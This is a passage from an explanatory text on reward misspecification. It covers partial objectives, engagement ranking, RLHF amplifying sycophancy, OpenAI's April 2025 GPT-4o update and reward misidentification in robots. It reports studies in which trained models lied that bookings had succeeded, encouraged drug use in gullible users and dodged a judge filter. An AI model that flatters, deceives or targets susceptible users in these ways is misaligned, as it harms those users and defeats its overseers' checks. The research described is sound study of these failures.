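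Utility rises and then falls because the benefits of each attribute diminish relative to its cost. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define the sensitivity of an attribute as

$$\frac{\partial U / \partial s_i}{\partial C / \partial s_i},$$

the utility gained per unit of resources spent on it. In the feed this is $1/(2s_i)$. At the start a unit of resources does seven times as much good in revenue as in diversity, and when revenue is at 7 and diversity at 1 the ratio is reversed.

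Their main theorem gives conditions under which such losses have no limit. First, for any level of utility, the states that are both possible and at least that good must form a compact set. Roughly, moving far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is impossible or worse than that level. Second, an omitted attribute must be able to fall low enough. Together these conditions guarantee that optimising any partial objective eventually takes utility below any given level, however low. Without compactness, a machine can maximise some partial objective while utility keeps returning to an acceptable level.

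The argument starts with the possible states that reach a given level of utility. Because this set is compact, one of its states has the highest partial objective. Lowering an omitted attribute slightly from there frees resources for a measured one, which raises the objective, so the objective's maximum must lie among states with lower utility. This step works only if the omitted attribute has room to fall, which is why there is a condition on its floor. In the feed, the loss stops at 14.1 because the constraint limits squares, so pushing diversity below zero would use up resources instead of freeing them.

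An ordinary video service that maximises viewing time meets some of these conditions better than others. Its objective omits things that subscribers value, such as sleep and variety. Resources are also limited, because a screen has few slots and an evening has few hours. While there is still slack, however, removing broken links or duplicate titles can improve everything at once. Diminishing benefits are also plausible, because a fifth hour of viewing is worth less than the first and causes more lost sleep.

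The worst possible outcome is harder to judge. If the service has a vetted catalogue, a subscriber might lose a night's sleep, but probably not much more. A platform that lets anyone upload videos can do much more damage. The theorem also assumes that the service keeps the same objective and pushes it to its maximum. Real companies revise their objectives, and unhappy subscribers cancel, which reduces viewing time and so makes the objective reflect some of the harm it left out. The theorem is therefore a better guide to the direction in which optimisation pushes a recommender than to how far it goes.

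One of the two remedies Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose is to forbid changes to the omitted attributes. If the partial objective correctly values the measured attributes while the others stay fixed, any gain in the objective is a gain in true utility. But the restriction can rule out any gain. With diversity and well-being fixed at 7, the feed has no resources left to shift, so revenue and quality stay at 1. It is also hard to make a machine leave a large set of attributes unchanged when nobody has listed them.

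The other remedy is to keep updating the objective. At regular intervals, people review the current state and either choose the attributes that utility is now most sensitive to or switch the machine off. This improves the feed until all four attributes reach 5, when the designers should stop. In general, it works only if the machine changes the world little between reviews and does not waste resources. A wasteful machine could destroy much well-being for a tiny gain in revenue, and then the only safe policy is to switch it off at once. The designers also need to know how sensitive utility is to well-being, which they left out of the objective because it was hard to measure.

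Combining the two remedies gives the strongest result. At each review, people pick out the most sensitive attribute and the least sensitive one, and the machine trades only those two against each other while everything else stays fixed. If $U$ is concave and $C$ is convex, this leads to the best possible state. For example, the feed could first trade diversity for revenue until both are at 5, and then trade well-being for quality. The combined method would still have to meet the practical demands of both remedies.

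### True quality and a spurious bonus

A model can also reward something that has no value. In January 2026 Gans published a simple formula for this case, which splits the reward into a true and a spurious part:

$$r = \alpha\, q + (1-\alpha)\, s.$$

Here $q$ is the probability that an answer is acceptable, $\alpha$ is the weight on the $q$ term, and $s$ is a feature, perhaps a confident tone, that won approval in the preference data but does not make answers acceptable in use. As before, training tilts the policy by $\exp(r/\beta)$, so a small $\beta$ magnifies the effect of differences in $s$ as well as in $q$.

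Gans illustrates the damage with a prompt that has two ordinary answers and a rare bad one:

| Answer | Reference probability | True acceptability | Spurious score | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| Fair | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| Rare and bad | 0.02 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

Before training, average acceptability is 0.743 and the correlation between reward and acceptability is 0.88. The reward correctly orders two different answers drawn from the reference policy 92 per cent of the time. But the bad answer has the highest reward, so as $\beta$ approaches zero, the policy gives it almost all the probability and average acceptability falls to 0.4.

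Milder training helps. By the formula, as $\beta$ decreases, acceptability first rises to about 0.86 near $\beta = 0.035$, because the policy replaces fair answers with good ones. It then falls, returning to its starting value at a $\beta$ of about 0.008 and reaching 0.55 at $\beta = 0.005$. The decline comes late because the bad answer starts out rare and its reward is only 0.02 higher than the good answer's. With a larger spurious bonus, the decline would start at a larger $\beta$.

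### Engagement and what people say they want

Social media companies have used this kind of selection on a huge scale. Their software typically predicts which posts a user will click on, reply to or linger over, and puts those posts first. This engagement is evidence of what people want, but people also engage with things that annoy them.

In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) tested how far engagement and what users say they want diverge on Twitter. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American users through an online platform for paid tasks. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that the engagement ranking would have shown each person, and the researchers fetched the ten latest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants saw both sets mixed together in random order and said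 whether they wanted to see tweets like each one. They also rated the emotions in the tweets and, for political tweets, any hostility towards the other side.

Overall, people liked the tweets picked by the engagement ranking slightly more than the latest ones, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower than the latest ones. Political tweets in the engagement feed also expressed more anger, by 0.75 standard deviations. Across all political leanings, the ranking favoured partisan tweets and tweets hostile to the reader's opponents, by 0.24 standard deviations each, and its choices made readers feel worse about those opponents. In Twitter's internal tests, the same ranking had made people spend more time on the platform than a chronological feed did. Judged by engagement, the ranking would therefore have been a success, even though users barely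 preferred its tweets overall and rated its political tweets lower.

These effects are modest, and survey answers are an imperfect measure of value, since people may give answers that make them look good. The study compared two feeds at a single moment and did not assign people to use either one over time, so it cannot show lasting effects. It also did not vary the strength of the ranking. The participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey, and they rated about twenty tweets in a row, which is different from scrolling past them.

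The researchers then tried ranking by what people said they wanted. They selected the ten best-rated tweets from the roughly twenty that each person had rated. This feed was less angry and less partisan than the engagement feed, but mostly because it dropped tweets from the reader's political opponents and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on opponents stayed about as common. When the researchers broke ties between equally rated tweets by choosing the less hostile ones, hostility fell sharply and people didn't see more content from their own side. Each person rated only about twenty tweets, half of them chosen for engagement, so this is weak evidence of how a full-scale feed of this kind would perform.

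Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which researchers assigned 2,000 American users of Bluesky, a social network that allows outside feeds, to one of three rankings for the eight weeks around the 2024 presidential election. Compared with a chronological feed, an engagement ranking raised the amount of moral outrage and political content by roughly 37 per cent before the election and nearly 80 per cent after it. The third ranking gave less prominence to very frequent posters and toxic posts. It reduced exposure to toxic posts compared with the engagement feed, and after the election its users said they enjoyed Bluesky more. The engagement feed did not significantly change what people posted, liked or shared. Bluesky's users lean left, so the results may differ elsewhere.

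It is less clear how long such effects last. Milli and colleagues cite earlier experiments on Facebook and Instagram that found no significant effect of the ranking on political polarisation. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) found that moving people on X (formerly Twitter) from a chronological to an algorithmic feed for seven weeks in 2023 increased their engagement and made their political opinions more conservative. Moving people the other way had little effect on their views or on whom they followed, according to a summary by Nature Asia. A change of opinion is not in itself a harm, but the asymmetry suggests that correcting a ranking may not undo its earlier effects.

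Part of the explanation may be how platforms combine different kinds of engagement. In *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked 715 American users of X about their basic values, such as caring for others, tradition and personal success, and used a language model to identify the values expressed in posts. The accounts people followed matched their own values fairly well, with an average rank correlation of 0.30. But among posts from those accounts, the algorithm tended to promote the ones that conflicted with the user's values, with a correlation of −0.15. This correlation was −0.23 for Democrats and only −0.04 for Republicans, and it was slightly positive for Republicans in a second sample.

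People generally liked and reposted posts that matched their values. Replies matched their values much less, and among Democrats the relationship was slightly negative, presumably because people reply to argue. Replies were only 6.8 per cent of the recorded engagement, but code that Twitter published in 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Epstein and colleagues suggest a feedback loop in which people argue with posts they dislike and the algorithm then shows them more. They did not test this causally, and their data on individual engagement came from only 149 people.

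### When errors cancel

A model that overrates some options underrates others, and over many choices these errors often roughly cancel. Whether they do depends on how the errors are related to quality, how strongly the system selects and how bad the worst options are.

Errors that are independent of quality do little damage even under strong selection. In the film catalogue at the start of this section, half of the winner's score was error, but its true value still rose with the number of films. Gans's formula gives the same result for training. Averaging over the spurious part, the policy multiplies the probability of answers with acceptability $q$ by

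$$\exp(\alpha q/\beta)\;\mathbb{E}\big[\exp\big((1-\alpha)s/\beta\big) \mid q\big].$$

If $s$ is independent of $q$ under the reference policy, the second factor is the same at every level of quality and disappears when the probabilities are made to sum to one. Training then has the same effect on quality as training on the true part alone with a penalty weight of $\beta/\alpha$. With $\alpha = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.1$, that is a weight of 0.17. The spurious part makes training less effective, but average quality still improves as $\beta$ falls. (This assumes that very large errors are rare enough for the average in the formula to be finite.)

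Independence is a strong assumption. In Gans's example, the worst answer gets the largest spurious bonus. The findings on X suggest something similar about replies, where the disagreement that makes a post unwelcome can also provoke people to respond.

Even when errors are associated with low quality, weak selection can leave people better off. In the example with one harmful answer in 1,000, drawing nine answers raised the average value from 0.49 to 0.80, even though the harmful answer had the highest score. But this depends on the harmful answer having a value of −10. If its value were −1,000, the average would be −0.50 with one draw and −1.33 with two, so the best policy would be not to select. Each of the first few draws adds about 0.1 percentage points to the chance of harm, which lowers the average value by about 1, more than any improvement among the harmless answers could raise it.

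Developers will find it hard to tell from a random sample whether they are in the safe case. A sample of 1,000 answers has a 37 per cent chance of not containing the harmful one. If they score many more answers and read the top-scoring ones, they are far more likely to find it.

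## Flattery and manipulation learned from users' approval

Reading the top-scoring answers helps only if the reader can see what is wrong with them. Flattery is easy to miss because it often pleases the people who rate the answers.

In this section, sycophancy means endorsing a user's false belief. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, measure it as the probability that a policy agrees with the user, averaged over prompts that convey a false belief. In one of their examples, a user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and adds that he thinks it can. A model that agrees is sycophantic. Giving the same wrong answer to a neutral question would be ignorance rather than sycophancy, and agreeing with a true belief is not a fault.

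A model can become sycophantic by inheriting labellers' bias towards agreeable answers. It can also learn to influence the people who rate it. For example, a booking assistant that falsely reports a successful booking may get a thumbs-up from a customer who would be furious if she knew the truth. Finding less biased customers would not help, because her preferences are sound and she gives the wrong rating only because the answer deceived her. Neither process requires the model to intend anything, since training reinforces whatever earned approval.

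### How training amplifies agreement

Let $A(x,y)$ be 1 if answer $y$ endorses the false belief in prompt $x$, and 0 if it corrects the belief. Since training tilts the reference policy by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, the trained policy's rate of agreement is the reference policy's average of $A\,e^{r/\beta}$, divided by its average of $e^{r/\beta}$. Subtracting the original rate gives the theorem that Shapira and colleagues prove:

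$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[A] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[A] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big(A,\, e^{r/\beta}\big)}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{r/\beta}\big]}.$$

Training increases sycophancy exactly when this covariance is positive, that is, when the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ is higher among agreeing answers ($m_1$) than among corrective ones ($m_0$). By the theorem, training multiplies the odds of agreement by $m_1/m_0$.

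A reference policy that agrees 20 per cent of the time has odds of agreement of 0.25. If the reward model gives agreement 1 extra point and otherwise scores all answers alike, training at $\beta = 1$ multiplies these odds by $e$, to 0.68, which raises the rate of agreement to about 40 per cent. With the same bias in the reward but stronger optimisation, at $\beta = 0.5$, training multiplies the original odds by $e^2$, to 1.85, which raises the rate to about 65 per cent.

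The effect is smaller if the reference policy rarely agrees with the user. An agreement rate of 1 per cent would rise to only 2.7 per cent at $\beta = 1$ and 6.9 per cent at $\beta = 0.5$.

For weak optimisation, where $\beta$ is large, $e^{r/\beta}$ is close to $1 + r/\beta$. If the reference policy agrees with probability $p$, the rate of agreement then changes by about

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{\beta}\,\Delta,$$

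where $\Delta$ is the average reward of agreeing answers minus the average reward of corrective ones. The direction depends only on this difference in means. In the example the formula predicts a rise of 1.6 percentage points at $\beta = 10$, and the exact rise is 1.65. At $\beta = 0.5$ it predicts 32 points, well short of the true 45.

Stronger optimisation gives more weight to the highest scores, which can reverse its effect on the rate of agreement. Suppose every agreeing answer scores 1, while 95 per cent of corrective answers score 0 and the remaining 5 per cent, which are excellent, score 5. Corrective answers average only 0.25, so weak optimisation ($\beta = 5$) raises the rate of agreement from 20 to 22 per cent. Under stronger optimisation ($\beta = 1$), the rate falls to 7.5 per cent because the policy moves towards the few excellent corrections. A few high-scoring flattering answers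 would have the opposite effect, so developers who check only average scores could miss them.

Best-of-N sampling works similarly, except that only the order of the scores matters. Shapira and colleagues show that the rate of agreement changes by $N\,\mathrm{Cov}(A, U^{N-1})$, where $U$ is the share of the reference policy's answers that score no higher than the given one. If agreement earns a bonus of 1 point, or even 0.01, and all else is equal, the sampler returns an agreeing answer whenever it draws one. The rate of agreement is then $1 - 0.8^N$, or 59 per cent for four draws and 97 per cent for 16.

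### From labellers' bias to a reward gap

Shapira and colleagues trace the gap $\Delta$ to labellers' comparisons between an agreeing answer and a corrective one. If the Bradley–Terry model holds and data are unlimited, the fitted score gap for each pair equals the log-odds that labellers prefer the agreeing answer. $\Delta$ is then the average of these log-odds over the pairs that the reference policy would produce. A gap of 1 point therefore corresponds to labellers choosing the agreeing answer 73 per cent of the time.

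Weak optimisation can slightly reduce sycophancy even when agreeing answers win most comparisons. For example, if nine in ten agreeing answers each beat a corrective one 65 per cent of the time, and the tenth is so crude that it wins once in 1,000, agreeing answers win 59 per cent of comparisons overall. But their average score is 0.13 lower than the corrective answer's, because the log-odds of the crude answer are so negative.

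When the Bradley–Terry model fits imperfectly, the gap can fall short of the labellers' average log-odds $B$. If all the true and fitted probabilities lie between $\delta$ and $1-\delta$, and differ by $\varepsilon$ on average, then

$$\Delta \;\ge\; B - \frac{\varepsilon}{\delta(1-\delta)}.$$

If the probabilities lie between 0.1 and 0.9 and the average error is 0.02, a bias of 1 still guarantees a gap of at least 0.78. If some probabilities reach 0.99, the same error could reduce the gap by 2 points, so the bound no longer guarantees a gap.

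This bias is toward whatever opinion the user holds. Labellers may reward agreement both with a user who exaggerates a drug's risks and with one who dismisses them. A dataset that represents both sides of every dispute equally can therefore still teach a model to agree with users.

Labellers may favour answers that agree with the user because agreement seems supportive, or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but did not test, that shared mistakes make sycophancy worse when the same person writes the prompt and rates the answers. This would apply to thumbs-up buttons, which let users rate answers to their own prompts.

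### Testing public reward models

To test whether real reward models favour agreement, Shapira and colleagues added remarks such as "I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure" to factual questions. In other prompts, the user challenged the model's first answer. For each prompt, they generated 128 responses, telling a language model to support the user's view in 64 and to put factual accuracy first in the other 64. They then scored the responses with three public reward models trained on human comparisons.

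The three reward models gave the agreeing responses a higher average score on roughly 30–40 per cent of prompts. The share was similar for all three, although the largest had about 7 billion parameters and the smallest 0.4 billion. The models favoured correction on most prompts, so optimising a policy against them would probably make it more truthful on those prompts and more sycophantic on the others.

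A second experiment confirmed this pattern. The researchers separated the prompts by which kind of response had scored higher, and applied best-of-N to a different language model. As $N$ grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreement had scored higher and fell on the others. That model was also more sycophantic after PPO training than before.

The 30–40 per cent figure is less certain than the direction of the effect. The two sets of instructions probably changed the style of the responses as well as their content, and Shapira and colleagues did not control for length or warmth. A reward model that gives higher scores to an encouraging tone would therefore appear to reward agreement. The instructions also produced equal numbers of both kinds of response, including some that an ordinary policy would rarely produce. In one prompt, the user asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests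 blue, so agreement is hardly an error. Companies also often use much larger reward models than these, trained on their own data.

### A penalty on agreement

Shapira and colleagues also derive a correction. They consider every policy that agrees with a false belief no more often than the reference policy does, and look for the one closest in KL divergence to the ordinarily trained policy. The answer is to train on a corrected reward for prompts that convey a false belief:

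$$r_{\text{corr}}(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda(x)\,A(x,y), \qquad \lambda(x) = \max\Big\{0,\; \beta \ln\frac{m_1}{m_0}\Big\}.$$

The penalty divides the odds of agreement by $e^{\lambda/\beta}$. Where training would otherwise multiply those odds by $m_1/m_0 > 1$, the penalty exactly cancels the increase. In the example with a bonus of 1 point, $\lambda$ is 1 at every $\beta$ and the agreement rate stays at 20 per cent. In the example with a few excellent corrections, $\lambda$ is 0.59 at $\beta = 5$ and zero at $\beta = 1$, where training already reduces agreement. The penalty is the same for all agreeing answers to a prompt, so better-written ones keep their advantage over worse ones.

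Computing a separate penalty for each prompt would take a lot of computation, so Shapira and colleagues suggest a single $\lambda$ for all prompts with false beliefs. Agreement then stays level on average but can still rise on some prompts. They credit Papadatos and Freedman with showing in 2024 that subtracting an agreement signal reduces sycophancy under best-of-N. The version from Shapira and colleagues is a theoretical result, and nobody has yet shown that it preserves the other benefits of training better than a cruder penalty would.

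The harder practical problem is detecting false agreement. Developers need to know when a user's belief is false, because penalising all agreement would also penalise correct answers. Their detector must also catch implicit agreement, such as an answer that mentions only the facts on the user's side. If it misses such answers, training against the detector will favour them.

### How much comes from preference training

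Even a perfect penalty of this kind would leave the policy as sycophantic as it was before preference training, when much of the problem may already exist. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three families of open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, after each training stage. One test measured how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects, another measured how often it takes the user's side on a matter of opinion, and a third looked for advice that protects the user's self-image too much.

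After the models were trained to imitate good answers, their sycophancy scores were already at least 92 per cent of what they would be after preference training. On the advice test, this earlier stage raised scores from 41–53 per cent to 74–84 per cent. Preference training then raised the score in four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points in those four, but the average change across all nine was close to zero.

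The results don't contradict the covariance theorem, which predicts an increase only if the reward favours agreement. All three scores rose for the OLMo 3 family of models but none rose for the SmolLM3 family, so the training recipe seems to matter. For all three families, Yang and colleagues also found that the preferred answers in the preference data were closer to the models' internal representation of sycophancy than the rejected ones, which is the bias the theorem requires. However, the imitation stage used 7 to 43 times as many examples, and these were about as sycophantic on average.

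The developers of these small models took part of the imitation data from larger models that had been through preference training, so some of the sycophancy in that data may still have come from preference training. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot trace this influence because the larger models' training recipes are secret.

Preference datasets also provide direct evidence of how much labellers favour agreement. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta, 2026) used a language model to grade how far the answers in three public datasets agreed with the user. The grader matched the majority of human judges on 92 per cent of 299 test items. In HH-RLHF, a dataset from Anthropic, the preferred answer was more agreeable than the rejected one in 35.5 per cent of comparisons and less agreeable in 24.9 per cent. The figures were 28.4 and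 19.8 per cent for Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on models' answers, and 15.8 and 14.3 per cent for Community Alignment, whose annotators come from five countries.

Training can still magnify a weak bias. With ties excluded, the HH-RLHF figures correspond to a bonus of about 0.35 points for the more agreeable answer. If that bonus applied to agreement with false beliefs, it would raise a 20 per cent rate of agreement to 26 per cent at $\beta = 1$ and 34 per cent at $\beta = 0.5$. The calculation is rough, because most of these comparisons are not between a flattering answer and a corrective one, and much of the preference is for agreement with true claims.

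The datasets differ most where agreement is harmful. On moral and interpersonal claims that the grader judged invalid, Chatbot Arena's voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 percentage points, while Community Alignment's annotators favoured the less agreeable one by 2.3. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest checking such categories separately and reweighting them before training. They also warn that in a dataset full of true claims, annotators could have good reasons to prefer agreement, and a model trained on their preferences could still learn to agree in general.

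Shapira and colleagues see their results as support for replacing human ratings with explicit rules or AI judgements, but an AI judge can have the same bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a language model to write grading instructions for attractive qualities such as supportiveness and social harmony. The instructions for social harmony rewarded answers that avoid contentious corrections "even when the user is factually wrong". They trained a small Llama model with each of 20 such sets of instructions, and again with instructions that favoured the opposite quality.

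After 1,000 training steps, the models trained on the attractive qualities agreed inappropriately in 39.9 per cent of tests, compared with 36.9 per cent for their counterparts. The gap had grown steadily from 0.3 points at step 10, which is consistent with optimisation amplifying a bias in the reward. The final gap was still small, even though the researchers had picked qualities likely to cause trouble. Qualities they picked at random had mixed effects.

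### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, and finished the next day. The new version flattered people. OpenAI later said the update also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

The update combined several changes, including new ways to use feedback and memory, and each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. In its early assessment, OpenAI said each change may have contributed to the sycophancy, and it believed that together they had weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". The added signal from thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks can sometimes favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI thought this had likely amplified the shift towards sycophancy. It had also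 seen users' stored memories make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a general effect.

Changing the weights could produce this result even if neither signal changed. Suppose the primary signal subtracts 1 point from an answer that agrees with the user, and the clicks add 2. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, agreement loses 0.4 points, so training discourages it. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, agreement gains 0.2 points, so training encourages it. OpenAI has not published its weights or an experiment that isolates the effect of the clicks, so nobody outside the company can tell how closely this example matches what happened.

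OpenAI's checks before the launch mostly looked good. In an A/B test, which compared a small group of users given the new version with other users, people seemed to like it. But such tests measure clicks, preferences and usage, so they can miss the same faults as a reward signal based on clicks. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, and some worried about its tone, though nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI's launch process had no test for sycophancy. OpenAI trusted the users' response over the testers' doubts, and later called this the wrong decision.

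By Sunday 27 April the company could see that the model was behaving badly. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It has since promised to treat problems with personality, reliability or honesty as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process, give more weight to expert testers and sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch.

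In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. This could help with flattery that people later regret, but it would do less for people who never discover that the model misled them.

### Singling out susceptible users

A model that knows something about the person rating it can learn to treat different people differently. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied this by having Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which its developer had already trained to be safe, talk to other language models playing the users. They then trained the model to favour the kind of conversation that received especially high ratings and avoid the kind that received especially low ones, and repeated the process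 with the new model.

The researchers built four kinds of situation, with about 128,000 different opening states in all. Some users asked for help with a booking that was bound to fail, some asked political questions, and some asked whether to try something risky, such as gambling. Others were struggling with a harmful habit and talked to the model as if it were a therapist.

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds when every simulated user rewarded it. The booking assistant learned to claim that failed bookings had succeeded. The adviser left out the drawbacks of risky choices, which made users more likely to make those choices and, in this simulation, to give good ratings afterwards. The therapy assistant encouraged drug use and violence in users who wanted that encouragement. The last behaviour is an extreme form of flattery, while the other two work by changing what users know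 or do. Williams and colleagues call all three behaviours feedback gaming.

They then gave most of the therapy users profiles suggesting independence, and these users preferred good advice. The rest, as few as 2 per cent, had profiles suggesting that they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, and rewarded it for encouraging their harmful habits. The model learned to encourage the habits of this group and to behave properly with everyone else, even in a version of the experiment whose profiles did not describe anyone as gullible.

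The closed-form policy shows why users can be targeted even when few are susceptible. A user's profile is part of the prompt $x$, and the formula adjusts the probabilities for each prompt separately, so the share of susceptible users does not appear in it. Suppose that encouraging a habit earns 1 point from a susceptible user and loses 1 point with anyone else. If 2 per cent of users are susceptible, encouraging everyone earns −0.96 on average, while encouraging only the susceptible users earns 0.02. A policy that can tell the groups apart therefore gains by targeting, which barely changes the average rating but harms one user in 50. In practice, a rare group also supplies fewer examples to learn from, so targeting could fail if the group is small enough. Williams and colleagues saw little sign of such failure at 2 per cent.

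The attempted remedies worked only in part. One of them, mixing ordinary safety data into every round of training, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when such data made up 75 per cent of the total, but it improved the model's scores on public tests of sycophancy and toxicity. Those tests were already weak detectors. After training in which only 2 per cent of users were susceptible, the model scored no worse on them than the original model.

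Another remedy used GPT-4o-mini as a judge to remove harmful conversations from the training data. The researchers tried four versions, including one that trained the model to avoid the conversations the judge had rejected. Filtering often reduced harm, but no version was clearly best. In the booking task, filtering stopped the lies, but the model learned to talk customers out of booking instead, for instance by asking whether they wanted to visit New York in such weather, and the judge had trouble recognising this as manipulation. In the therapy and political tasks, the judge caught most of the harmful conversations, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from borderline cases that passed the filter.

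The model's written reasoning gave no clear warning either. When the researchers asked it to reason before answering, it almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. Such reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer, so it is weak evidence about any strategy behind the advice.

The experiments show what this kind of training does when users' ratings can be manipulated, but not how many real users give such ratings. Williams and colleagues did not use real people, because of the cost and the ethical problems. They wrote the instructions that made simulated users reward harmful advice, and they call the setup for risky choices unrealistic. Most of the simulated users ran on the same small language model as the chatbot. Training also became unstable in conversations of up to ten turns, so the main results cover only one or two turns. Gemma-2 models with up to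 27 billion parameters learned similar behaviour, so the results are probably not a quirk of one model.

Paid labellers are harder to single out, because a model usually has no information about the labeller who will rate its answer. It can still learn tricks that work on labellers in general. But if the labellers hold the conversations themselves, their messages can reveal who they are.

### Profiles and current models

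Many assistants now read a profile or past conversations before answering, so they have the kind of information that the simulated targeting relied on. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models, including Claude 4.6 Opus, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on messages from invented users that were written to invite the model's agreement. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 7.0 percentage points on average. The rate rose for every model, by amounts ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 points for GPT-4o Mini.

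A profile of somebody else had little effect, so the extra text alone does not explain the rise. When a long conversation about mathematics and science separated the profile from the message, the rate was only 2.4 points higher than without any profile. The models also agreed inappropriately more often with users who seemed unwilling to hear disagreement. Without a profile, they did so for 34 per cent of messages from these users and 14 per cent of messages from those who seemed most open to disagreement.

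This experiment shows that the models' agreement depends on who seems to be asking. It does not show that they had learned to exploit anyone, because it did not train any model on users' approval. The messages were deliberately difficult and the profiles were synthetic, so the rates are a poor guide to everyday use. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that assistants should sometimes leave the profile out when a question calls for factual correction.

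Without any profile, the models' rates of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.2 to 48 per cent, so high rates are not inevitable. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic describes sycophancy as "markedly improved" compared with Sonnet 4.6, but adds a caveat about "wet blanket" responses. A developer who penalises agreement too heavily risks producing a model that objects when the user is right.

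## When the model is used on cases unlike those it learned from

A reward model can give flattery too high a score even on the kind of answer its labellers rated. Other errors appear only when the model scores cases unlike those people judged, a difference statisticians call distribution shift.

Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, write the probability of a recorded comparison as a product:

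$$P(x, y_1, y_2, c) = \mu(x)\;\pi(y_1 \mid x)\,\pi(y_2 \mid x)\;P(c \mid x, y_1, y_2).$$

Here $\mu(x)$ is how often question $x$ comes up, $\pi$ is the policy that wrote both answers, and the last factor is the probability that people give the label $c$, which indicates the preferred answer. The questions, the candidate answers and people's preferences can each change after the developers collect their data.

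The questions change if labellers compare answers to everyday queries and a hospital then uses the chatbot for questions about drug doses. The answers can change even if users keep asking the same things. If labellers compared short answers from the reference policy, optimising the policy against the preference model's scores may itself cause a shift towards long answers full of headings and lists, which few labellers saw. Preferences can differ between groups, as when labellers like a breezy tone that users in another country find rude. They can also change over time, as when a film subscriber has a baby and starts wanting shorter films.

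When only the questions or answers change, the right score for each answer stays the same. A model that had learned the right scores everywhere would still be accurate, but real models learn them only for cases similar to their training data. When the model is used for people whose preferences differ from those of the original labellers, even a perfect model of those labellers gives wrong scores, and no test on their judgements can reveal the errors. A launch in a new country usually changes both the questions and the people.

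### Why a held-out test misses a spurious cue

Developers usually take their held-out comparisons from the same source as the training data. If that source contains a spurious cue, an irrelevant feature that correlates with quality there, a model can score options by the cue and still do well on the test.

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) describes a reward learned for a simulated robot that feeds a patient with a spoon. The reward should depend on how far the spoon is from the mouth, in any direction. In nearly all the training clips, the spoon approached from the front, so moving it further back also brought it closer to the mouth. The learned reward favoured moving the spoon further back, and the robot trained on it moved the spoon towards the patient's head and even behind it.

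A simplified version shows why the test does not catch this. Let $p$ be the spoon's final position in centimetres, positive in front of the mouth and negative behind it. The true score is $-|p|$ and the learned score is $-p$. The two scores agree on the order of any pair of clips that both end in front of the mouth. Suppose 2 per cent of clips end behind the mouth, with the same distribution of distances as those in front. About 3.9 per cent of pairs then have one clip on each side, and the learned score gets half of these wrong. It also gets wrong the 0.04 per cent of pairs in which both clips end behind the mouth. Its accuracy is therefore 98 per cent. Yet the learned score keeps rising as the spoon moves behind the mouth, so an optimiser will choose a spoon 30 centimetres behind the mouth, which scores 30, over one at the mouth, which scores 0.

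Tien and colleagues trained reward models for three tasks, each on 52,326 comparisons. They then trained one set of policies on the learned rewards and another on the true ones.

| Task | Accuracy on held-out pairs | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

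The optimisation had worked. In the feeding task, the policy trained on the learned reward averaged 277 by that reward, while the policy trained on the true reward averaged only 124. By the true reward, their averages were −27 and 129 respectively. The first policy had therefore found behaviour that the learned reward rated more highly than good feeding.

In the reaching task, the robot arm folded up and spun. The reward model's input included the angles and speeds of the joints, which did not affect the true reward. When the researchers removed these features, performance improved drastically, but accuracy on held-out pairs rose only slightly. Across their experiments, held-out accuracy poorly predicted the quality of the resulting policy.

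A computer generated all the labels in the main experiment from the true reward, so human bias cannot explain the failures. But the experiments used small networks controlling simulated robots, so they provide little evidence about how often the same failures occur in large language models.

### Training a fresh agent

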